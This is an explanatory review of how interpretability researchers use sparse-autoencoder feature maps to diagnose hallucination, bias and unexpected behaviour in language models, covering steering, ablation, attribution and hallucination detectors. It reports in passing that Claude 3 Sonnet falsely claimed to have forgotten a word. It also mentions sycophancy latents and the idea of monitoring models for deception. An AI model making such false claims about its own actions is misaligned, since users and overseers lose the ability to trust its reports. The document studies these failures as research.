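# Using feature maps to diagnose hallucination, bias and unexpected model behaviour

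## What a feature map is and what a diagnosis has to show

A feature map is a labelled collection of the concepts that researchers have found inside a neural network, arranged so that related concepts lie close together. Researchers build these maps for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by breaking a model's internal activity into thousands or millions of components and describing each one in a few words. This work is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Some researchers in the field want to use the maps for diagnosis, which means looking for the components responsible when a model states a falsehood, treats people differently because of their names or does something its developers never intended.

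### A wrong birthday

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report a small failure of this kind in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

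An outside observer can see that the dates are wrong and that they disagree, which suggests the model was guessing. It is harder to tell why it guessed when the instruction allowed it not to answer. An internal signal may have wrongly marked the name as familiar, or a signal that the name was unfamiliar may have had too little effect on later stages of the computation. The text of the answer is consistent with both explanations, but they call for different repairs.

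The birthday is a hallucination, a fluent statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support. Kalai and colleagues separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt (DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK"), from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Bias is a systematic difference in output caused by an attribute that should not matter, such as a name that signals race. One answer is enough to show a hallucination, but detecting bias usually requires comparing many answers.

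Unexpected behaviour is a looser category, covering anything a model does in use that its developers did not intend. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a mild case in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. When the researchers asked the model to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although its architecture makes that kind of forgetting impossible.

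### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for each token is a list of numbers called an activation. A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, just as a list of two numbers marks a point on a plane.

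A feature is a concept or property that researchers think the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space. On this view, if two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, the activation is the weighted sum a₁W₁ + a₂W₂. The best-known evidence comes from older work on word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers several definitions of a feature, including any function of the input and any property that humans can understand. It tentatively adopts a different one: a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

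A neuron in a real network seldom responds to only one property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

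Elhage and colleagues showed how this can happen by training tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of the inputs, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Packing features together this way causes interference, since any one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the interference does little harm. Larger spaces also have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

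Theorists still work with this toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that when the network represents no more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions can stay at right angles. If it represents more, the directions must overlap, and the network may still leave some features out.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes one activation, rewrites it as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. Each entry is called a latent. Many papers call these entries "features", but a latent is a unit of the autoencoder, and researchers disagree about whether it matches something the language model itself uses.

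The version that Templeton and colleagues trained works as follows. An encoder computes the strength of each latent i from the activation x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A decoder then adds up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, together with a fixed vector c:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

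Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average over a large sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder trades for fewer active latents. Including the length ‖dᵢ‖ prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to compensate. A penalty on total strength is known to make the autoencoder underestimate how strong the active latents are. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses autoencoders whose penalty counts the active latents instead.

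Researchers do not specify which concepts an autoencoder should learn. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The map omits whatever the autoencoder does not reconstruct, which could include the cause of the model's failure.

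An invented example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose someone asks a model when a certain basketball player was born, and the activation at the end of the player's name is x = (5.1, 4.0). The autoencoder has three latents, one more than the space has dimensions, and c is zero.

| Label of latent | Encoder weights | Offset | Strength | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised person | (1, −0.75) | −0.1 | 2.0 | (1, 0) |
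| Basketball | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 5.0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Film titles | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

For "recognised person", the encoder computes 5.1 − 3.0 − 0.1 = 2.0. For "film titles", the weights give 0.14 because of slight interference, but the offset brings the result below zero, so ReLU sets it to zero. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). This differs from the original by 0.1 in one coordinate, so the squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (2 + 5) = 0.07, and the loss is 0.01 + 0.07 = 0.08.

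Now suppose the rest of the model computes a score, the first coordinate minus half the second minus 2, and gives a date if the score is positive and declines otherwise. The score is 5.1 − 2 − 2 = 1.1, so it gives a date. Removing "recognised person" leaves (3.1, 4.0) and a score of −0.9, so the model declines. Removing "basketball" instead leaves (2.1, 0) and a score of 0.1, so the model still gives a date. The decision to answer therefore depended on "recognised person", even though "basketball" was by far the stronger latent.

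### From latents to a map

A trained autoencoder produces directions but doesn't label them. To label a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the latent is most active. They then give these passages to a language model and ask it for a description that fits them all, which they use as the label (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*).

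Labels need testing. Templeton and colleagues took four latents with simple labels and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the label fitted the text at roughly 1,000 activations of each. The label fitted well where a latent was strongly active and less well as the activity weakened. They found it harder to measure how reliably a latent becomes active whenever its concept is present. An investigator who finds the "recognised person" latent inactive therefore cannot conclude that the model failed to recognise the person.

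The map's layout is based on the latents' decoder directions. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the invented example, "recognised person" and "basketball" score 0.6. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the neighbours of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Yosemite further away. Nobody put this geography in by hand, and its presence is the main reason to think the layout is meaningful.

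Researchers draw the map by grouping similar latents into clusters and flattening the space with UMAP, a method that links each point to its nearest neighbours and searches for a two-dimensional layout that keeps linked points together. Bricken and colleagues drew an early map from 4,096 latents of one autoencoder and 512 of another. Hussein and colleagues mapped 16,384 latents from a Google model, coloured them by hierarchical clustering, in which small groups nest inside larger ones, and had a language model name the clusters. Flattening distorts distances, so the map is better for finding candidates than for measuring anything. Points that sit together on it are usually close in the original space, but the gap between two distant clusters carries little information. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, lets visitors search some 50 million latents and other vectors by label, or enter a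 text and see which ones activate.

Whether a feature map includes a concept depends on how common the concept is. Templeton and colleagues estimate that an autoencoder needs around a billion working latents before it has one specific to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens of training text. An obscure person will therefore rarely have their own latent, and a diagnosis of the wrong birthday would have to rely on more general latents, such as ones for unfamiliar names.

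### Who proposed the diagnostic use

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues listed what a good decomposition would make possible. One item, demonstrating that a network is using a given property of the data when producing its output on a specific example, comes close to a definition of diagnosis. They worked with a one-layer model.

The proposal reached a wide audience in May 2024, when Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet results and described them as "a rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states. The company suggested that the same techniques might be used to monitor models for deception, to steer them away from bias, and as a "test set for safety" that would catch problems left over after ordinary training. It also said that the latents covered a small subset of the model's concepts, and that finding all the concepts by the same method would take far more computation than training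 the model had. In the technical paper, Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work did not show that any feature was useful for safety.

Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) made the tools public for models that anyone can download. It included more than 400 autoencoders, with over 30 million latents in total, for two sizes of Gemma 2. Google DeepMind hoped, among other things, that the release would lead to better safeguards against hallucination. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers every size of Gemma 3, discusses diagnosis more explicitly. It says that when a system does not behave as expected, poor visibility makes it hard to "pinpoint the exact reason", and it invites researchers to debug unexpected behaviour and audit AI agents. The product page for *Gemma Scope* also mentions bias and says autoencoders can help locate "the source of issues". These are statements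 of purpose, and none of the announcements reports a completed diagnosis.

### Steering, ablation, attribution and probes

Steering means adding or strengthening a feature's direction while the model runs, to see how the output changes. The simplest method replaces the activation x with x + αd, where d is the latent's direction and α is a chosen strength. Templeton and colleagues instead held a latent at a fixed multiple of its highest observed value, usually between −10 and 10, and left the part that the autoencoder could not rebuild unchanged. They generally had to go outside the latent's natural range to get an interesting effect, and at around 100 times the maximum the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating one token. In the "forgotten" word example, they set a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum, and the model revealed the word and explained that it could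 not forget. Strengthening a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. These results show that a latent can change an output, but not whether it contributed to the original false claim.

Ablation is the opposite operation, in which the experimenter removes a feature from the activations and checks whether the behaviour persists. The rest of the failing case stays in place, so the result is more direct evidence of what produced the failure. Ablation is slow because each latent at each token needs its own run of the model. If the behaviour persists, the result is also ambiguous, because another latent may carry the same information.

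Attribution estimates the effects of ablation without all those runs. The experimenter picks two possible next tokens and computes how sensitive the gap between their scores is to small changes in the activation. Multiplying this sensitivity along a latent's direction by the latent's strength gives its estimated contribution. In the invented example, the estimates are 2 for "recognised person" and 1 for "basketball", which match the drops in score from ablation because the scoring rule there is a simple sum. Real models are not linear, so the estimate is approximate. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.81 between attribution and the measured effect of ablation, compared with 0.12 between a latent's raw activity and that effect. One of the prompts asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers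 was among the five that mattered most to the answer, "Sacramento", but ranked only 70th by activity. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it is still a reason not to assume that the most active latents on a map caused the output.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property, for instance whether an answer is false. It needs labelled examples but no autoencoder, so it is the usual alternative to latents. The standard score for both is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If a detector gives three false answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two true answers 0.5 and 0.2, it orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.83. Templeton and colleagues compared seven latents with directions computed from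 only one or two positive and negative examples each. In two cases the simple directions steered the model about as well, and in five only the latents worked. Steering with latents had already succeeded in all seven cases, so the comparison favoured latents. Templeton and colleagues concede that with more examples the simpler methods may do as well or better, but claim that latents have the advantage of being able to reveal a concept nobody thought to label in advance.

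### The four questions

A full diagnosis of the wrong birthday, or of any other failure, has to answer four questions:

- Which features were active when the model failed?
- Do those features predict the failure in other cases?
- Do they cause it?
- What in the model's training produced them?

A latent can be active on an input and predict an error without causing it. A latent for rare surnames might be active on Kalai's name and predict invented birthdays quite well, because training data contains little about people with rare surnames. Ablating it could still change nothing. An experiment by Ferrando and colleagues gives better evidence of causation. They asked a version of Google's Gemma 2 about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, and the model declined to answer. When they strengthened a latent that is normally active on names the model can recall facts about, it invented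 an answer. The result makes false recognition a plausible cause of hallucination, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek-V3 went wrong in the same way.

The question about training can have an answer that doesn't involve features. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on errors from the statistics of the training text. Producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true from false, and nothing about a name helps to tell a true birthday from a false one. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the text, a model trained only to predict that text should invent at least about 20 per cent of birthdays, but it will rarely get a national capital wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give no credit for that answer, and developers select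 models that guess. This argument accounts for how often models invent birthdays, but an investigator needs evidence from inside a model to explain why it answers about one name and declines to answer about another.

Studies that use feature maps differ mainly in which of the four questions their design can reach.

| Design | What the investigators do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the labels of the latents active on a failing prompt | Which features were active |
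| Prediction | Test on fresh cases whether latents separate failures from successes | Whether features predict the failure |
| Intervention | Steer or ablate a latent and compare outputs | Whether a feature can cause the failure, or whether the failure depends on it |
| Matched pairs | Change one attribute of the input, such as a name, and keep the rest | Whether the attribute changes the output, and which latents change with it |
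| Comparison before and after training | Compare the features of two versions of a model (model diffing) | Which features a stage of training added or altered |
| Analysis of training data | Look for training examples that activate the suspect latents | Which data may have produced them |
| Planted faults | Train a known flaw into a model and see whether investigators find it | Whether a method reaches the right answer |
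| Checks for false findings | Repeat the analysis where there should be nothing to find | Whether a result would have appeared anyway |
| Real investigations | Combine methods on a model in use or close to release | Any of the four, without an answer key |

The designs that examine training mostly identify possible causes of a failure. If a latent grew stronger during a stage of training, or certain documents activate it strongly, that stage or those documents may have produced the failure. Confirming this requires retraining the model without them and checking whether the failure goes away.

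## Inspecting the map of a model's features

Researchers usually begin a diagnosis by reading feature labels and looking at neighbouring features on the map, because this takes little effort. The oldest well-documented success comes from image classifiers, and it depended on an experiment done after the inspection.

### Activation atlases

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as "fireboat" and "wok". Each point on their map was a whole activation, not a latent, because they had no sparse autoencoder. They ran a million photographs through the network, kept one activation from a random position in each, and used UMAP to arrange the activations in two dimensions. Then they laid a grid over the layout, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a synthetic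 image to represent that average. The atlas is a grid of these images, with animal heads in one region, lettering in another and fruit sorted mostly by colour. They also used an attribution estimate to label each cell with the category it most supports.

To see how the network tells two categories apart, researchers plotted activations by how much more each one supported the first category than the second. When they compared "great white shark" with "grey whale", they noticed a picture on the shark side that looked like the red stitching on a baseball. They guessed that the network was using one detector for both baseball stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale should push the network towards shark. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger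 baseball, it changed to "baseball".

Carter and colleagues then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the model's answer to the intended category in about two cases out of five, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise to check that a patch was not working simply by covering the original object. Pasting noodles onto a frying pan was less effective at changing the answer to "wok". This fits the map, where the noodle pictures lay closer to the middle of the comparison between frying pans and woks.

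The atlas therefore helped people find a weakness they had not known to look for, and the patches confirmed it. But many comparisons yielded no usable patch, the team tested only one network, and patches designed by computer optimisation fool classifiers far more reliably. Carter and colleagues also had an easier task than someone diagnosing a failure, who has to explain the one that occurred, because they could pick any weakness visible in the map.

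### Maps of language models

Templeton and colleagues found several clusters around a latent for immunology on the map of Claude 3 Sonnet. One was about people with weakened immune systems, others were about particular diseases and about antibodies and vaccines, and a cluster about legal and social immunity was well apart from these. The level of detail depends on the size of the autoencoder. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. A larger map gives an investigator more specific candidates, but also more latents to check for any one idea.

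Some of the latents concern things that go wrong in models. One is active on text about gender imbalance in professions, such as a remark that most nurses are women. Several relate to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, including one that is active on lavish praise. Another is active on errors in computer code, and Templeton and colleagues checked its label with unusual care. They first saw it respond to a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a Python program, so it might have been a latent for Python or for spelling mistakes. But it was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on division by zero, which involves no misspelling, and it was not active on misspellings in English prose. These comparisons ruled out both of those labels without changing the model's activations. They did not show that the latent covers every kind of coding error, and the researchers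 suspect that there are many other latents for such errors.

*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, published in 2024 by the interpretability company Goodfire, maps an openly available model from Meta. It describes clusters for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, and the sounds and letters of words, as well as a cluster of latents labelled with different cognitive biases. Goodfire had not verified that the latents in the bias cluster have distinct effects, so two latents labelled with different biases may affect the model's output in the same way. Latents for formatting tokens and for repeated text, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, were separate from the main group of latents on the map. Goodfire suggested that these latents might have unusually large magnitudes, or that the model and the autoencoder had memorised the repeated text. If either explanation is correct,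 readers can infer little about what these latents mean from their isolation.

Many of the 16,384 Gemma Scope latents on Google's map concern programming. Hussein and colleagues think this probably reflects the training data, which researchers can examine more directly by mapping it. Someone diagnosing a model's behaviour will therefore find many fine-grained latents for some subjects and few for others.

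### From one bad answer to a hypothesis

Claude 3 Sonnet's false claim to have forgotten a word shows how an investigator might work through a single case, starting with where to look for active latents. Templeton and colleagues examined those active immediately before the model's final response, since whatever shaped the response should have affected them by then.

The next step is to list the active latents. There may be a few hundred for one token, and the strongest often concern punctuation, syntax or particular words, so sorting by strength would miss much of what matters. On the prompt about Kobe Bryant, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution scores. Investigators without attribution scores can narrow the list by comparing prompts. Templeton and colleagues often kept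 only the latents that were active on every prompt about a subject and inactive on prompts about something else. For the forgotten word, a sensible comparison would be a request that the model can carry out, such as repeating the word.

One latent on the list had the label "internal conflicts and dilemmas". The investigator can read the texts that activate it most, which include people describing themselves as torn or in a quandary, and look up its neighbours. For open models, a latent's Neuronpedia page shows both, along with the machine-written label, and ranks neighbours by cosine similarity. Anthropic describes neighbours of the conflict latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that concern trade-offs, opposing principles, emotional struggle, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22". These neighbours fit the label, which makes it more credible, and none of those described relates to memory.

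The model plausibly represented the request as a dilemma, perhaps between obeying the user and telling the truth. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened the latent, the model told the truth, which counts against blaming the latent for the false claim. Neither the latent's label nor its neighbours had indicated which way it would influence the answer.

### Distances on a flat map

The neighbours in that example came from cosine similarity in the full activation space. Reading them off a two-dimensional picture is riskier. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined latents from a small Gemma 2 model. They found two, both related to music albums, that were nearest neighbours in the original space but that UMAP had separated. They warn that dissimilar latents can also appear as a cluster. Their tool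 adds a second view, which covers the latents with small overlapping balls in the original space and links any two balls that share a latent.

Better software cannot remove the problem altogether. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) treat a dataset as a network in which each point is linked to its neighbours. They ask how many dimensions a drawing needs if linked points must lie within some distance r and all other pairs must lie further apart than a set fraction or multiple of r. For nearly all possible networks, this number grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so two or three dimensions are too few for a large map. For example, if a latent has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another, a flat page cannot show them all correctly. At most five points can lie within r of a centre while staying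 more than r apart from each other, so the map must put one neighbour too far from the latent or two neighbours too close together. Some simple networks, such as chains and rings, do fit on a page, and the theorem does not give the amount of distortion in any particular feature map.

The clusters on a map can also be misleading. Carter and colleagues used t-SNE, an alternative to UMAP, for some of their comparisons. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that this method can draw the same sharp clusters from strongly clustered data or from data with almost no clustering. t-SNE turns the distance d between two points into a weight, exp(−d²/2σ²), and divides it by the sum of the weights from the same point. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies all these weights by exp(−C/2σ²), but the division cancels that factor, so the picture stays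 the same. If C is large, however, all the distances become nearly equal and the data have hardly any clusters left. Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE often draws distant outliers inside a cluster, which could hide an unusual latent.

Their proof does not cover UMAP, which most maps of language models use, but UMAP has related faults. It does not preserve global structure, and it tends to make unevenly dense data look evenly dense (*Embryology of a Language Model*, 2025).

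*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that analysts commonly read meaning into the gaps between clusters anyway. An investigator who finds a promising group on the map should compute the similarities between the features' original directions.

Closeness on a map can also mean that two latents have similar labels, whatever their directions. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) arranges 36,864 latents from the small model SmolLM2 by the wording of labels that a language model wrote. This makes a large collection easier to browse, but a latent with a bad label ends up in the wrong place. For example, one latent's label covers "yaml", the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes" and "nasal", and the latent sits in a group for programming and symbols.

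### Labels that mislead

Bad labels are common. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave three interpretability researchers sample texts and three machine-written labels for each of 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B, and asked them to judge the labels. The researchers judged that between 45 and 51 per cent of the latents had adequate labels. Most of the others were active on texts with no coherent pattern, so rewording the labels would not have helped.

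These percentages are rough because each researcher gave a final verdict on only about 100 latents by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. When checked against a reference set, the classifier's verdicts scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the researchers' own verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65. However, all three researchers agreed that incoherent latents were the main problem. Automatic scores were a weak safeguard because, used alone, they passed 58 per cent of the incoherent latents in the reference set as well explained.

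An accurate label can also mislead. One latent in the same collection was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own latent. Kim and colleagues report that each label looked right until one of the researchers compared the two latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar problem, called feature absorption, in which a general latent stops responding wherever a more specific one takes over. For example, a latent for numbers may be inactive on dates, which could mislead someone investigating why a model gave the wrong birthday.

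### Concepts missing from the map

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them, even in their largest autoencoder. Common chemical elements almost always had a latent, but rarely mentioned ones did not. About 65 per cent of the largest autoencoder's 34 million latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million that were.

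When a concept has no latent of its own, the model may still have the concept, and the autoencoder may still represent it through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An investigator searching the labels for the city's name would find neither latent.

Other gaps come from decisions about what to map or publish. The Claude 3 Sonnet map covers one layer in the middle of the model, and on some prompts its latents revealed no useful intermediate steps, possibly because the relevant computation happened earlier or later. Yan and colleagues did find differences between layers, with latents for food and for electronic devices mixed together in the early layers of their model and more clearly separated in the deeper ones. Goodfire removed about 3.5 per cent of its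 Llama 3.3 70B latents before release because they either were never active or concerned harmful content. Someone investigating harmful output might have needed the harmful-content latents, although safety researchers could ask for the full set.

### Features about bias and biased output

Even a well-labelled latent usually represents a subject, and a model can represent a subject without acting on it. The gender-bias latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on text that discusses inequality between men and women at work. A model would need a concept like this to recognise a biased job advertisement or explain why it is unfair. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened the latent and had the model complete a sentence about a nurse, it both followed the stereotype by favouring female pronouns and commented on it by saying that women had historically dominated the profession. Anthropic draws the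 same distinction for sycophancy, saying that the latent for lavish praise shows only that Claude could be sycophantic.

The problem is worse when the labels are alarming. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself and excluded the latents that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. These latents might be active in a model with hostile aims, but they might also be active in a harmless one explaining that it is not like the robots in films. The researchers warn against inferring malicious goals from them.

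Inspection can show that particular latents were active at a particular point and suggest a hypothesis precise enough to test, but it cannot show that the latents caused the answer or what in training produced them. An apparent pattern may also be an artifact of the method, which researchers can check by repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. One failing prompt does not show whether a latent is related to failure, because the same latent may be just as active when the model answers correctly.

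## Studies that test whether features predict hallucinated answers

A latent that was active during one false answer is more likely to contribute to hallucination if it is usually active during false answers and usually inactive during true ones. To check for this pattern, researchers grade hundreds or thousands of answers and measure how well latents distinguish false answers from true ones. This evidence is correlational, so it cannot show that a latent helps to produce the errors.

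### From graded answers to a score

Most studies start by asking a model many questions with known answers, often from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions.

The researchers then grade each answer, either by comparing it with the reference answer or by asking a stronger model to judge it. Their rule for doubtful cases affects how hard the test is. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, asked every question ten times and kept it only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. This gives clean labels, but it drops the questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which are probably the hardest to classify.

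Each answer has one grade, but each of its tokens has its own list of latent strengths, so the next step is to pool these lists into one. Max pooling keeps each latent's highest strength across the answer. If a latent has strengths of 0, 0, 3.1 and 0 over four tokens, its pooled value is 3.1. Some studies skip pooling and use only the last token's strengths.

Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match the grades by luck. Researchers therefore select latents on one part of the data and test them on another. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ranked latents by the gap between their average strengths in the two classes, which for hallucination would be:

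gapᵢ = | average of fᵢ over false answers − average of fᵢ over true answers |

They kept the latents with the largest gaps, 16 or 128 of them in the main experiments, and trained a logistic regression on their strengths. This classifier multiplies each strength by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The last step is to score the classifier, usually by AUROC, on examples not used for selection or training.

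### Detectors built from latents

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, applied this design to Gemma 2 9B with a more elaborate selection step. They first looked for the layers where true and false answers diverge. At each layer they took the squared distance between an answer's latent strengths and the average strengths over true answers. False answers were hardly further away than true ones up to layer 22, but the difference grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35, so the researchers kept those 13 layers. They then scored each latent:

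Cᵢ = fᵢ dᵢ · (u_wrong − u_correct)

Here fᵢ is the latent's strength, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and the two u's are the directions the model's final step uses to score the wrong and correct tokens. A high Cᵢ means the latent's direct contribution favours the wrong token. Chen and colleagues kept the top 100 latents, which they describe as 100 out of 131,072. But 131,072 is the size of one layer's autoencoder, so the 13 layers together had about 1.7 million candidates.

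The detector, trained on the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, reached an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out answers from that benchmark and 0.80 on 4,000 answers to TriviaQA questions. The best alternative, which used ordinary activations from several layers, scored 0.84 on HaluEval and 0.79 on TriviaQA, so the detector's lead shrank from 0.09 to 0.01 on the new questions.

Chen and colleagues also link four latents to types of hallucination. One was active when the model wrongly gave the year 1993, and another when it shifted a number, for instance by four years. The other two were active when it swapped names, such as Tesla for Edison or Tolkien for Rowling. The evidence that these are natural types is weak, because the researchers built their dataset so that half the errors were numerical and half were swapped entities, and they picked the four latents partly because the examples that activated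 them most strongly were all hallucinations. They call the latents causal, although their experiments varied only the detector and never removed a latent from the model. Some of their figures are also inconsistent, such as the AUROC on TriviaQA, which is 0.80 in the main results and 0.84 in an appendix.

Other detectors target retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents supplied with the question and hallucinates if it departs from them. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) used max pooling and selected latents by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a latent's value reduces uncertainty about the grade. On answers that Llama 2 7B had written for the benchmark RAGTruth, their detector scored 0.84, against 0.75 for the best of about 20 other methods. With the larger Llama 2 13B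 on another benchmark, the scores were closer, at 0.86 and 0.84.

Individual latents were also informative. One in Llama 3.1 8B was active on numbers and dates that the documents did not support, such as an age of 34 for someone whose age was not in the source. A detector built on such latents can point to the suspicious words. When Xiong and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B this information and asked it to revise its answers, human graders found hallucinations in 56 per cent of a sample of 45, down from 71 per cent. A warning alone lowered the figure to 62 per cent.

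However, the detector worked better with the latents' raw values, before the activation function sets the weak ones to zero. On one benchmark, accuracy with a small Llama model fell from 69 to 56 per cent when the researchers used the sparse values instead. Some of the useful information was evidently in weak signals that a feature map leaves out.

Latents did much less well on medical questions in a small hackathon project with Llama 3.1 8B. The team showed the model medical questions with a student's proposed answer and trained several classifiers on its latents to predict when it would hallucinate. The classifiers were right about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. The team also asked the model two questions about each of some 2,500 diseases. Latents with labels such as "the assistant needs clarification" were more often active for diseases the model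 did not know, but none was active almost exclusively for those diseases. Ferrando and colleagues had found latents in smaller Gemma models that separate known from unknown names more sharply. The hackathon team suspected that a larger model has partial knowledge of many diseases, which makes known and unknown ones harder to separate.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, asked a broader question, which was whether latents can show that a prompt lies outside what a model can handle. Their score needs no graded answers:

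F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ fᵢ(x) log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by its typical value, s. In the second term, pᵢ is the share of training examples on which latent i is active, and rarer latents get more weight. A latent active on half of the examples adds nothing, while one active on one in a thousand has its strength multiplied by about 6.9.

The researchers trained a small model on simple stories without typing errors, then gave it stories with errors. With an error in every word, nearly 30 per cent more latents were active than on clean text. In Llama 3.1 8B, errors in just 5 per cent of words cut accuracy on a multiple-choice exam from 67 to 51 per cent, and the number of active latents rose as the researchers added errors. The typing errors may have independently caused the drop in accuracy and the rise in active latents. These averages also do not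 show that the model failed on the questions that activated the most extra latents. The request for Kalai's birthday was ordinary, cleanly typed English, so a count of active latents might not have flagged it.

### Detectors without an autoencoder

Researchers can also predict hallucinations from a model's neurons. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, trained a sparse classifier on TriviaQA answers and found that it could do this with fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Across six models, the classifier detected false TriviaQA answers with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 per cent when it used the same number of random neurons.

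The same classifiers gave mixed results on questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Accuracy was 72 to 97 per cent for five of the models but only 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, lower than the score from random neurons. In one of those five models, random neurons reached 81 per cent, so a high score on this test does not require special neurons.

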